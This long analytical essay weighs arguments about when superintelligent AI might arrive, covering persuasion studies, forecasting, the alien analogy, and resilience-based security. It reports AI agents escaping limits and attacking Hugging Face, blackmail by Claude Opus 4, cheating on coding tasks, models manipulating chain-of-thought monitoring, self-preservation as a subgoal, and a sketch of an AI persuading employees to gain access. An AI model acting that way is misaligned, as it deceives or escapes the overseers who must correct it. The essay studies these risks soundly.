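The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

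In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These results undermine the reasoning behind the prediction, because AI should not have beaten world-class debaters so clearly if trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion. The results do not strictly refute the prediction itself, which is about getting people to act against their own interests. People who change their minds about a policy aren't necessarily acting against their interests, and someone who gives a few pence to charity may be glad they did. The human persuaders also lacked even simple tools, since they couldn't paste in prepared text.

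The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most earlier research is limited mainly to public policy and Western participants.

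The fading of persuasion matters a great deal in an election campaign, where voters have to stay persuaded until they vote, but much less when an AI system needs one employee to approve one request. Text conversations with paid strangers are poor evidence of how an employee would respond, because an employee has rules to follow and colleagues to ask, and may lose their job by giving in.

### Superiority without a single scale

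The incoherence objection is weaker than it first appears, because one thing can be better than another without a common scale. Suppose forecasting, persuasion, planning and engineering are the abilities that matter for gaining power. An AI system that is better than people at all four is better overall, however anyone weights them. A common scale is needed only if the AI system is better at some of these abilities and people are better at others.

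AI currently persuades better than humans in text, forecasts about as well as professional forecasters, and directs long research projects badly. Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2036 has to expect AI either to overcome its remaining weaknesses or to need only the abilities it already has. That prediction is uncertain but coherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that AI should be compared with people who use AI. This reply works as long as the people contribute something. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant made human forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. The experiment shows how much AI can help people, but not that people would still improve the forecasts of a system as good as the best ones of late 2026. A canvasser who pasted in every word from an AI would be as persuasive as the AI but would add very little.

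### Many fast copies

An AI system may also gain an advantage without any superhuman insight. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that models could not compete with the best people. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), although he still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse. He now thinks judgement matters less to forecasting than he used to, because people often rely on it when proper analysis would take too long. A model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is 80 times faster, and a company can run many copies at once.

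Copies of an AI help most when a job can be divided into parts. They help much less with a single difficult judgement, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Ding and Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models from different companies predict all 104 matches. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none forecast better than the betting market.

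A standard formula shows why this matters. If n forecasts have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is r, then:

error variance of the average = error variance of one forecast × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

Averaging a hundred forecasts cuts the variance of the error by 99% if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the forecasts of even an unlimited number of AI copies cuts it by only 20%.

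Approaching many people helps more when a plan needs only one success. Suppose each employee that an AI system approaches has a 1% chance of giving it access. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. But if each employee also has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reports it is about one in five million. Mass persuasion makes it easier to gain access, but it also makes opposition much harder to avoid if someone acts on the reports.

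### Supervision as future work

These obstacles don't protect people who give power away. A company that lets an AI system run its purchasing gives the system access and money, and has no reason to oppose it if it seems to work well. The deferential chief executives in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* would be giving power away too.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control because supervising AI will make up more and more of their work. They think requiring a person to approve every decision is an extreme form of oversight that usually fails, because it gives up much of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving everything without scrutiny, or a less careful competitor wins. They expect people to invent better methods as AI spreads, and they draw on established principles of computer security, such as giving each program only the access it needs for its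 task.

The obvious objection is that competition could wear down these better methods as well. Any useful check costs time or money, and a company gains from keeping it only if:

cost of the check < reduction in the chance of failure × the company's own loss from a failure

Suppose a team of supervisors costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. If a failure would cost the company $50 million, the team saves it an average of $500,000 a year, so the company is better off without the team. If the same failure would cost society $500 million in total, the team saves society an average of $5 million a year. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that business incentives support supervision when a careless company pays for its own mistakes. When others bear most of the harm, regulators have to supply the missing incentive before competing companies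 have all dropped supervision.

Supervisors also have to recognise a bad decision. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Professional supervisors would have more time, records of what the system did, and other AI systems to help them check. But if their main evidence were the system's own explanation of its decisions, they would be in much the same position as the participants.

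## The comparison with an alien invasion

People who fear superintelligent AI often compare it to aliens, the most familiar example of beings that might be far more capable than humans. The comparison has three versions. In the first, a superior civilisation has announced that it is coming and humanity does nothing to prepare. In the second, AI works so differently from a human mind that nobody can be sure what it will do. In the third, humans must share the planet with a more intelligent competitor. An objection to one version often doesn't work against the others.

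### The email and the telescope

The version in which aliens announce their arrival in advance comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In a passage TIME quotes from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, aliens email humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. The writer Sam Harris told an earlier version in a 2016 talk, crediting Russell and putting the arrival 50 years away. Harris was responding to AI researchers who said superintelligence was too distant to worry about yet.

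Hinton has compared AI to aliens in several ways. In May 2023, as he was leaving Google, he said it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite noticed because "they speak very good English", according to The Spectator Australia's *'We may be history'* (2023). In a 2025 interview, summarised in Keen On America's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, he argued that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. He has put the fleet about ten years away. In October 2026, Constantin reports, he told the Guardian that "we're creating alien beings" and have only "a couple of years to adapt".

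| Year | Who made the comparison | Time until the aliens arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Harris, crediting Russell | 50 years |
| 2019 | Russell | 30 to 50 years |
| 2023 | Hinton | They have already landed |
| 2025 | Hinton | About ten years |
| 2026 | Hinton | "A couple of years" to adapt |

Not all versions of the comparison are forecasts. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson quotes Russell calling the arrival of superintelligent AI "inherently unpredictable" and giving a personal timeline of about eighty years, much longer than the 30 to 50 years in the alien comparison. Russell argued that a civilisation with decades of warning should still start preparing, which is compatible with doubting every short forecast.

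### Testing the arrival argument

Written out as an argument, the arrival version has four premises:

1. Something far more capable than people is coming.
2. People know roughly when it will arrive.
3. Nobody knows what it wants.
4. When something like that is coming, people should prepare urgently.

Few people would dispute the fourth premise, so the argument depends on whether the first three are as true of AI as they would be of an alien fleet.

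Superintelligent AI doesn't exist yet, unlike an alien fleet seen through a telescope. A defender of the comparison can fairly reply that today's AI systems do exist and are improving quickly, which is like seeing the shipyard where a fleet is being built. The results of 2026 have made this reply much stronger. But a busy shipyard is better evidence that someone is trying to build a fleet than that the ships will work as planned.

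The date causes more trouble. Astronomers who saw a fleet could calculate its arrival:

time until arrival = remaining distance ÷ average speed

Observers of an approaching alien fleet could measure its distance and speed. For AI, the distance is the improvement still needed and the speed is the rate of future progress, and forecasters disagree about both. Suppose the remaining distance is between 5 and 20 years of progress at the ordinary rate, and the actual rate is between half and twice the ordinary one. Superintelligence would then arrive in two and a half to 40 years, a range that includes both Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts.

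Anyone who uses the telescope story to argue that superintelligence is ten years away is assuming the conclusion, because the ten years come from a forecast about AI. The story only makes that forecast vivid. Headlines can add to the confusion by making a judgement sound more like a measurement. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, covered lectures by Hinton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell".

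The third premise is partly true. People know far more about AI than they would about an approaching alien fleet, because they build, train, test and sell it. They can also try out a version of AI and change it, which they could not do with a fleet. In September 2026 OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026). A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours.

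Hinton says that AI systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*), so he doesn't describe their aims as completely unknown. The danger he describes comes from subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself. In an interview with Nicholas Thompson, he gave the example that travelling from Switzerland to North America requires getting to an airport (Digital Watch, 2025, *Are we creating alien beings?*). Gaining power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so he expects agents to adopt both as subgoals.

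That is a much more specific worry than "nobody knows what it wants", and researchers can test it by giving agents ordinary goals and watching what else they try to do. Calling it an invasion also assumes that the AI would be hostile. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, so by his own estimate it would probably spare humanity, and nobody would call the arrival of an alien fleet with those odds an invasion. He told Thompson that such numbers are "just gut feelings", and Keen On America quotes him as saying that the figure means "nobody's got a clue what's going to happen".

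A more accurate story would put the half-built fleet in a shipyard on Earth, with owners who disagree about when it will be finished and earn money from each ship. People in this story could delay the fleet or refuse to build it, which they can't do in the original. But the original also leaves out the problem that AI companies compete to finish first, since nobody profits from speeding up an alien invasion.

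The revised story still supports preparation, though of a different kind. Constantin says that on the day the Guardian interview appeared, Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for a global organisation to write rules for containing AI models with hacking skills and to log escapes. People can judge that proposal by what current models do, without accepting any date for superintelligence.

### Omaar's alien invasion

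The policy analyst Hodan Omaar used the same comparison in 2023 to reach the opposite conclusion. Omaar's *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous* responded to a one-sentence statement from AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Omaar argued that, by the same reasoning, governments should also make defence against an alien attack a priority. Many astronomers think intelligent life probably exists elsewhere because there are billions of galaxies, and Stephen Hawking warned that advanced aliens might come to conquer. Yet countries still explore space, and no leader proposes spending as much on defence against aliens as on pandemics.

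Omaar is right that a disaster can be possible without being probable, and that warnings from famous scientists don't show that it is probable. Political attention is also limited, and Omaar worried that governments would neglect practical work such as using AI to improve health care and make transport safer.

But the parallel is weak on the most important point, which is evidence of progress. Nobody has seen aliens approaching Earth, and if they could come at any time in the next billion years, the chance that they come in a particular decade is tiny. AI researchers, however, can watch their systems improve from month to month, and several of the world's largest companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. Omaar also wrote that people who fear extinction give no evidence, "or even explanation", of how it would happen. That was too strong even in 2023, because writers such as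 Bostrom had already offered detailed explanations, though many were speculative.

In Hinton's comparison, people have clearly seen the alien fleet through a telescope, whereas in Omaar's they only have a general belief that aliens probably exist somewhere. Neither comparison provides evidence that would settle whether superintelligence is close, so a reader who already thinks it is will find Hinton's apt, and a reader who thinks it is speculation will prefer Omaar's.

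### A strange mind

The strange-mind version of the comparison includes no claim about dates, so most of these objections don't apply to it. Its most prominent recent statement is *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026). After the title, the essay uses the word "alien" only once, in a warning about "an alien intellect exceeding our own", and otherwise explains in ordinary terms what Pachocki finds strange.

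Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times and produces a system whose overall behaviour nobody can fully describe. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists can in a brain. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and get harder to interpret as the systems improve.

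He also accepts a point that Narayanan and Kapoor use against the idea of superintelligence, that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence. But he argues that an AI system only has to surpass people at enough things, not at everything, to be very useful or very dangerous, and that its uneven abilities make it harder to know how capable it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary with the same main title, adds that a system that is better than people at only some things could still make itself better at everything.

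Pachocki's main concern is generalisation, meaning whether a system applies the values it learned in training to new situations. His example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents didn't try to manipulate people into giving them access, but they ignored other boundaries and acted against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. A person who had learned the same rules might also have broken some of them, but OpenAI could not predict which ones its agents would break.

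OpenAI's main check on this is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI often has to supervise.
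- They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

This is good evidence that the people who make AI may not fully understand it. OpenAI may benefit when the public thinks its models are powerful, but it gains much less from admitting that it is losing its best way of checking them. But this evidence is about understanding and control. Pachocki's separate expectation that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement rests on internal results that outsiders haven't seen.

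### Alien drives or human ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AI trained by anything like present methods to develop preferences very different from human ones and, once it is powerful enough, to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The most detailed reply on the Effective Altruism Forum is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They wrote it for Mechanize, an AI company they co-founded, and say at the start that critics accuse their work of endangering the world.

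Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim that AIs "steer in alien directions" with six kinds of incident. For example, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die in a scenario that Anthropic invented. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is "distinctly human, not alien", since people blackmail, cheat and flatter one another, and Hitler was himself human.

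They have a point, since models learn from human writing, and Hinton agrees that a model learned blackmail by absorbing text from the internet. If both human-like and inhuman behaviour counted as signs of alien drives, no observation could count against the theory. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. That is possible, but the suspicion is unreasonable without specific evidence.

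However, human-like motives would not make a powerful AI safe. One reader of the Forum post pointed out that a single human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, because people want different things and are often selfish. Barnett and colleagues stress that harmful behaviour is rare in today's chatbots, but rare failures matter more when a system has more power, and a company running millions of copies will see even very rare ones.

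The two sides also disagree about a second analogy, between AI training and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares note that nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. They think it will be just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think it is more like learning in a brain than like evolution, and that upbringing predicts values fairly well. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

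Barnett and colleagues make the stronger argument about mechanism, because direct control over the network should make training more predictable than breeding. But training can still be unreliable. The Hugging Face attack came less than ten months after their essay, and OpenAI's agents had learned some of their values but didn't apply them throughout. Upbringing has the same weakness, since most thieves were told as children not to steal. The incident shows that training can fail in ways its designers didn't foresee, but it falls far short of showing that trained systems have hidden aims of their own.

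### A rival species

The rival-species version of the comparison adds competition for control. In November 2026, Hinton told Channel 4 News that people were not working nearly hard enough on how "we can share the planet with a super-intelligent AI" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). In the Guardian interview a month earlier, he was willing to be "selfish and choose humans", according to its headline as reposted on a discussion site (reinheitsgebot, 2026, *AI Godfather*).

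Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, likened developing superintelligence to summoning an alien species that people can't control. Jagran's *'हम किसी एलियन को बुलावा दे रहे'* (2026) reports this along with his warning that such AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. *Бывший исследователь Anthropic Коксон сравнил ИИ с разумом пришельца* (Куницына, 2026) reports that he told ABC News he found the idea of a digital mind alarming because people don't fully understand its motives or nature. This reason fits the version of the comparison about how strange such a mind would be, but it doesn't support his end-of-decade date.

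Hinton's best argument for treating AI as a rival is that copies of a model can share far more of what they learn than people can. Developers can train the copies on different data and then average the changes, so that every copy gains from what the others learned. People have to use sentences, which Hinton estimates carry around 100 bits each. Copies of a model with a trillion connections can share trillions of bits at once, and one trillion bits is equivalent to ten billion sentences. No earlier technology or biological species had this advantage. At present, though, the developer decides when to combine the copies and what they learn from.

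AI also lacks some of what makes animals compete. Animals inherit a drive to survive and reproduce because ancestors without it left fewer descendants. Companies decide how many copies of an AI to run, and they choose the next version largely for its usefulness to customers. Hinton accepts that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation, but argues that it would adopt survival as a subgoal because it has to keep running to achieve its other goals. That argument supports the possibility of conflict, but it doesn't show that AI systems from different companies would be like a single species with common interests.

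Hinton often uses more familiar comparisons than aliens. In the conversation with Thompson that Digital Watch published, he likened today's AI to a "very cute tiger cub", which is a good pet until it grows up. He has also compared people to three-year-olds and AI to adults. Heren, writing for the radio station LBC, quotes him saying that an adult could get a group of small children to hand over power by promising free candy for a week. The example explains how a more capable party could win without violence, although people facing AI have laws, police and other AI systems, which toddlers don't.

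Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarises a lecture called "Living with Alien Beings", in which Hinton looked for an example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The only one he found was a baby controlling its mother, which is possible because evolution made mothers unable to bear a baby's crying. He therefore proposed building AI that cares about people the way a mother cares about her child, but admitted that the idea "is not very good".

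Hinton's search was too narrow, since generals command cleverer privates, and elected politicians control armies and the scientists who build their weapons. These cases may not carry over to superintelligence, because humans differ from each other in ability much less than Hinton expects people and AI to differ. But they suggest that institutions can also keep a more intelligent party under control, which the comparison to two species alone in nature leaves out.

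Thinking of AI as a common rival could at least help countries cooperate. Hinton argues that governments can't work together on cyber-attacks because they carry them out against each other. But none of them wants AI to take over, so a country that learned how to prevent it would have good reason to tell the others.

### Whether to use analogies at all

Barnett had earlier written an essay against most of the analogies people use for AI risk. He thinks they establish almost nothing important about how real AI systems behave, while giving the impression of a credible model. To him, the word "alien" suggests beings with no history in common with humans, minds that share none of our social concepts, and a Hollywood species bent on extermination. The first two descriptions fit current models badly, because these models learn from an immense amount of human writing. People disagree about whether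 the third fits.

Barnett also noticed a double standard. When he compared AI to domesticated animals, he got far more objections than he thought a comparison with aliens would get, even though people have thousands of years of experience with domesticated animals and none with aliens. He pictured AI that people deliberately shape to fill human roles in society. One reader objected that this implicitly compared AI to children, who grow up among people and usually turn out well. Barnett replied that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument, but the exchange shows how hard it is to describe an unfamiliar technology without comparing it to something.

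Several readers defended the comparison with aliens. They argued that familiarity does not make two things similar, and that people can imagine friendly or indifferent aliens as easily as hostile ones. In their view, "alien" just means unpredictable, and the word is less likely to create false confidence than a comparison with today's chatbots, which could lead people to assume that future systems will be equally manageable. This is a good defence of someone who says only that nobody knows how a superintelligent AI would behave, but not of someone who adds a fleet, an invasion and a date, since those details are quite specific.

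Another reader suggested judging an analogy by the point it supports instead of by its overall resemblance. Physicists compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings even though fields can't be tied in a knot. By that standard the alien email analogy works well, because it shows that people can respond too casually to a distant but serious event.

Hinton also compares AI to aliens. In the abstract of his MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he says he will speculate about why the public isn't more scared, and he names the belief that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only repeat patterns in text. People do worry about AI less than he would like, and very few Americans name technology as the country's most important problem. Whether this is complacency or a reasonable choice of priorities depends partly on the forecast of how close and serious the danger is.

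### Electricity is also an analogy

Critics of the alien comparison often use one of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and the table shows how each comparison fits:

| Feature | Alien fleet | Electricity | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make it and can change it | No | Yes | Yes |
| It pursues goals over many steps | Yes | No | Agents do |
| It can help to improve itself | Probably | Hardly | Yes, with human direction |
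| Experts can predict its behaviour well | No | Yes | Only in part |
| History shows how people adopt it | No | Yes | A few years so far |

Electricity has an advantage as a comparison because historians can measure how long factories took to replace their shafts and belts, whereas every detail about the alien fleet is invented. But good records about electricity are not evidence that AI resembles it. We can apply the history of electricity to AI only where the causes of delay are the same. An organisation that has to retrain its staff and rewrite its rules will face much the same delay with AI. Electric motors never designed better motors or wrote the plans for installing them, so we can learn little about those abilities from the history of electricity.

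Barnett and colleagues also argue that electricity, like cars and planes, became much safer because people used it, saw what went wrong and fixed it. They say the same has happened with AI, since OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and corrected problems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method will stop working, because engineers can correct an AI while it is too weak to resist, but their methods have to work the first time on one that could kill everyone.

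Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but still can't take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in the same middle range, where people can observe failures and survive them. Whether it does depends on how fast capabilities grow, which brings the dispute about safety back to forecasts. If a system goes from manageable to overwhelming in a few months, people may have time for only one or two rounds of correction.

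Learning from mistakes also requires people to notice them. When an electrical fault starts a fire or trips a fuse, an engineer can trace the cause, and the fault behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. An AI that can manipulate its own reasoning may behave differently when inspected, so Pachocki's report of weaker monitoring is a more serious objection to the electricity comparison than any argument about aliens. But OpenAI did discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face, so people can still learn from failures of that size.

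### Effects on readers

No published experiment appears to have tested how the alien comparison changes what people believe about AI. Hinton may be right that it makes a neglected danger easier to take seriously, and Barnett may be right that it leaves people with a false picture, but both are guessing about its effect. The effect of Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity also appears to be untested, and that comparison might reassure some people more than the evidence justifies.

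Researchers could test this cheaply by giving a large group of people the same facts about AI, with the alien fleet comparison added for some, a comparison with electricity for others and no comparison for the rest. They would then ask everyone when superintelligence is likely to arrive, how dangerous it would be and what governments should do. If the fleet comparison raised people's concern without changing the dates they predicted, it would be working as Russell intended. If it also made those dates earlier, it would be misleading people, because the story contains no information about when superintelligence will arrive.

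## Risk as weakness in particular systems

Hospitals, banks and power companies have to decide how to protect themselves while experts still disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Some critics of short forecasts would start from those decisions, asking what is vulnerable, which attackers or faulty AI systems might break it, and how to protect it.

### A formula for risk

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies a general formula for risk to warnings about AI:

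risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of a harmful event, such as a cyber-attack. Exposure is the value of everything the event could damage, and vulnerability is the fraction of that value it would destroy.

Suppose a successful attack could cost a group of hospitals up to $100 million. With poor defences, an attack would cause half of that loss, so vulnerability is 0.5. Good backups and separate networks would cut vulnerability to 0.1.

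| Chance of an attack each year | Expected yearly loss at 0.5 | Expected yearly loss at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
| 80% | $40 million | $8 million |

The better defences divide the expected loss by five, however likely an attack is. The hospitals can therefore rank security measures without agreeing on the hazard, but they can't set a budget without agreeing on it. If the improvements cost $3 million a year, they are worth buying when the chance of an attack is 20%, because they reduce the expected loss by $8 million. At 2% they reduce it by only $0.8 million, which is less than they cost.

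Benthall uses the formula mainly to ask what people mean when they say AI could cause extinction. The exposure is every human life, but "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. Newport has suggested a more exact one, agents that work unsupervised for long periods with dangerous equipment. Benthall thinks even this can misidentify the hazard. If someone uses an agent to design a deadly virus, the virus is the direct hazard, and the agent only makes it cheaper to create. Benthall therefore finds it strange that such warnings cause alarm about AI and so little about the underfunding of work on epidemics.

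If an AI agent could invent such a virus, people might eventually invent it without one. Benthall concludes that laws and health systems should guard against these viruses whoever designs them. That seems right, but it also matters how much longer people would take without AI. One extra year would hardly help, while 50 might be enough to build the defences. AI also matters if it greatly changes the hazard. If it makes an attack ten times as likely while better defences cut vulnerability to a fifth, the risk still doubles.

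In other warnings, AI itself is the hazard. Benthall quotes Hinton telling the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Benthall would ask about weaknesses here too, including the AI's own. Agents need electricity and components, which people could cut off, and somebody has to pay to run them.

### Attackers who choose their target

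The formula works well for a flood, which doesn't look for the town with the lowest wall. An intelligent attacker does look. Suppose ten equally valuable hospitals all have a vulnerability of 0.5, and nine of them reduce it to 0.1. Average vulnerability falls to 0.14, so an attack on a random hospital would do 72% less damage on average. An attacker who checks first will choose the tenth hospital and do as much damage as before. For that attacker, a better formula is:

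risk = hazard × the largest value of (exposure × vulnerability) among the targets

The three factors also affect one another. A bank that holds more money attracts more thieves, so greater exposure increases the hazard, while strong defences may deter thieves. AI can raise all three factors by making attacks cheaper, finding flaws faster and giving organisations new systems to protect. If each factor doubles, risk rises eightfold, whereas someone who studied only one factor would expect risk to double.

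Defenders should therefore spend first on valuable targets with weak protection. In their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended, and they want them to get the AI-assisted security testing that large technology companies already have.

### The case for resilience

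Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they borrow a definition from Marchant and Stevens, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and extend it to include preventing harm after a shock. A shock could be a sudden improvement in what attackers can do, or the theft of a company's best model. Governments can also try to predict risks, restrict a technology as a precaution, or make companies pay for damage afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think prediction and precaution work badly for AI because its risks are hard to identify before people use it.

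Resilience matters more if restrictions on models won't last. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and anyone can already download open-weight ones. Because rivals catch up quickly, a restriction might give defenders a few months to prepare, but a hospital that didn't prepare in that time would still be vulnerable.

Models also often lack the information needed to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password. The criminal might use AI to search social media profiles, choose a target and write a convincing email. Each task could be innocent, and a model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. A developer could give the model access to more of the user's private data to improve its assessments,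 but that would create a new target for thieves.

Defences elsewhere don't depend on who wrote the phishing email. A filter can block it, a browser can warn about the false website, and an operating system can limit what a thief does with a stolen password. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* distinguishes three kinds of measure: those that avoid harmful use, those that defend against the first harm, and those that remedy what follows. Remedies could include a bank reversing the fraudulent payment.

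The argument about context is weaker for the most dangerous requests. A model needs little context to correctly refuse to help an anonymous novice make a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse can hinder casual attackers, but they don't want to rely on it as the main protection.

Kapoor and Narayanan find some encouragement in the history of computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had fuller access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a very bad period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

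They sort the measures they want into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building knowledge and skill, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts into government.
- Preparing direct defences, including early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and help for defenders who want to use AI.
- Spreading AI and control over it more widely, through open-weight models and several competing regulators.

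Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three groups will help however AI develops. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously for now. They still can't avoid forecasts completely, because the value of openly releasing powerful models depends partly on how powerful the next ones will be.

They argue for spreading control because concentrating it creates a weakness. If thousands of products use the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows.

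Governments have neglected resilience so far. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the difficulty of getting many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, especially in the United States, where restricting a few AI companies is easier. Their explanation is plausible, but it also counts against their proposal, because a policy that needs dozens of organisations to act may fail if too few of them do, even if it is better in principle.

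### HAWK, a weakness found in time

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers wanted it to resist quantum computers, which might break many of today's schemes. The American standards agency NIST was considering it, and it had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The model discovered a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. One of its agents dismissed exploiting it as infeasible, but another worked out how. The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, although larger keys remained impractical to attack.

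Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The next day the designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete. No product used the scheme, so nobody lost anything.

People might soon have found the same weakness. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had been working on a similar attack and believes that only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later that week. However, the Anthropic researcher who worked with Claude was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. AI may therefore let more people find such flaws, even when it finds them only slightly sooner than specialists would.

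The outcome would be worse if criminals found a similar flaw in a cipher that banks already used, because they would have good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve. Defenders may also take longer to confirm a flaw than AI takes to find it. In a second project, Claude took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

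### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. The table follows the company's account, as reported in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), and adds the weakness that each step used:

| Date | What happened | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer looking for an AI coding product installed altered software | Untrusted download on a work device |
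| September | A false recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test containing malicious code | A stranger's code on a work computer |
| 20 October | The attackers used that computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach two wallet engineers' devices | Internal tools that gave a route to other computers |
| 29 October | They reached the service that approves transfers and emptied wallets | A digital pass, found on one of those devices, with too much authority |

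The security executive Ori Segal thinks the only new part of the Binance hack was the use of the company's own AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Companies have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI, but much less time considering how attackers could use the AI that companies install themselves.

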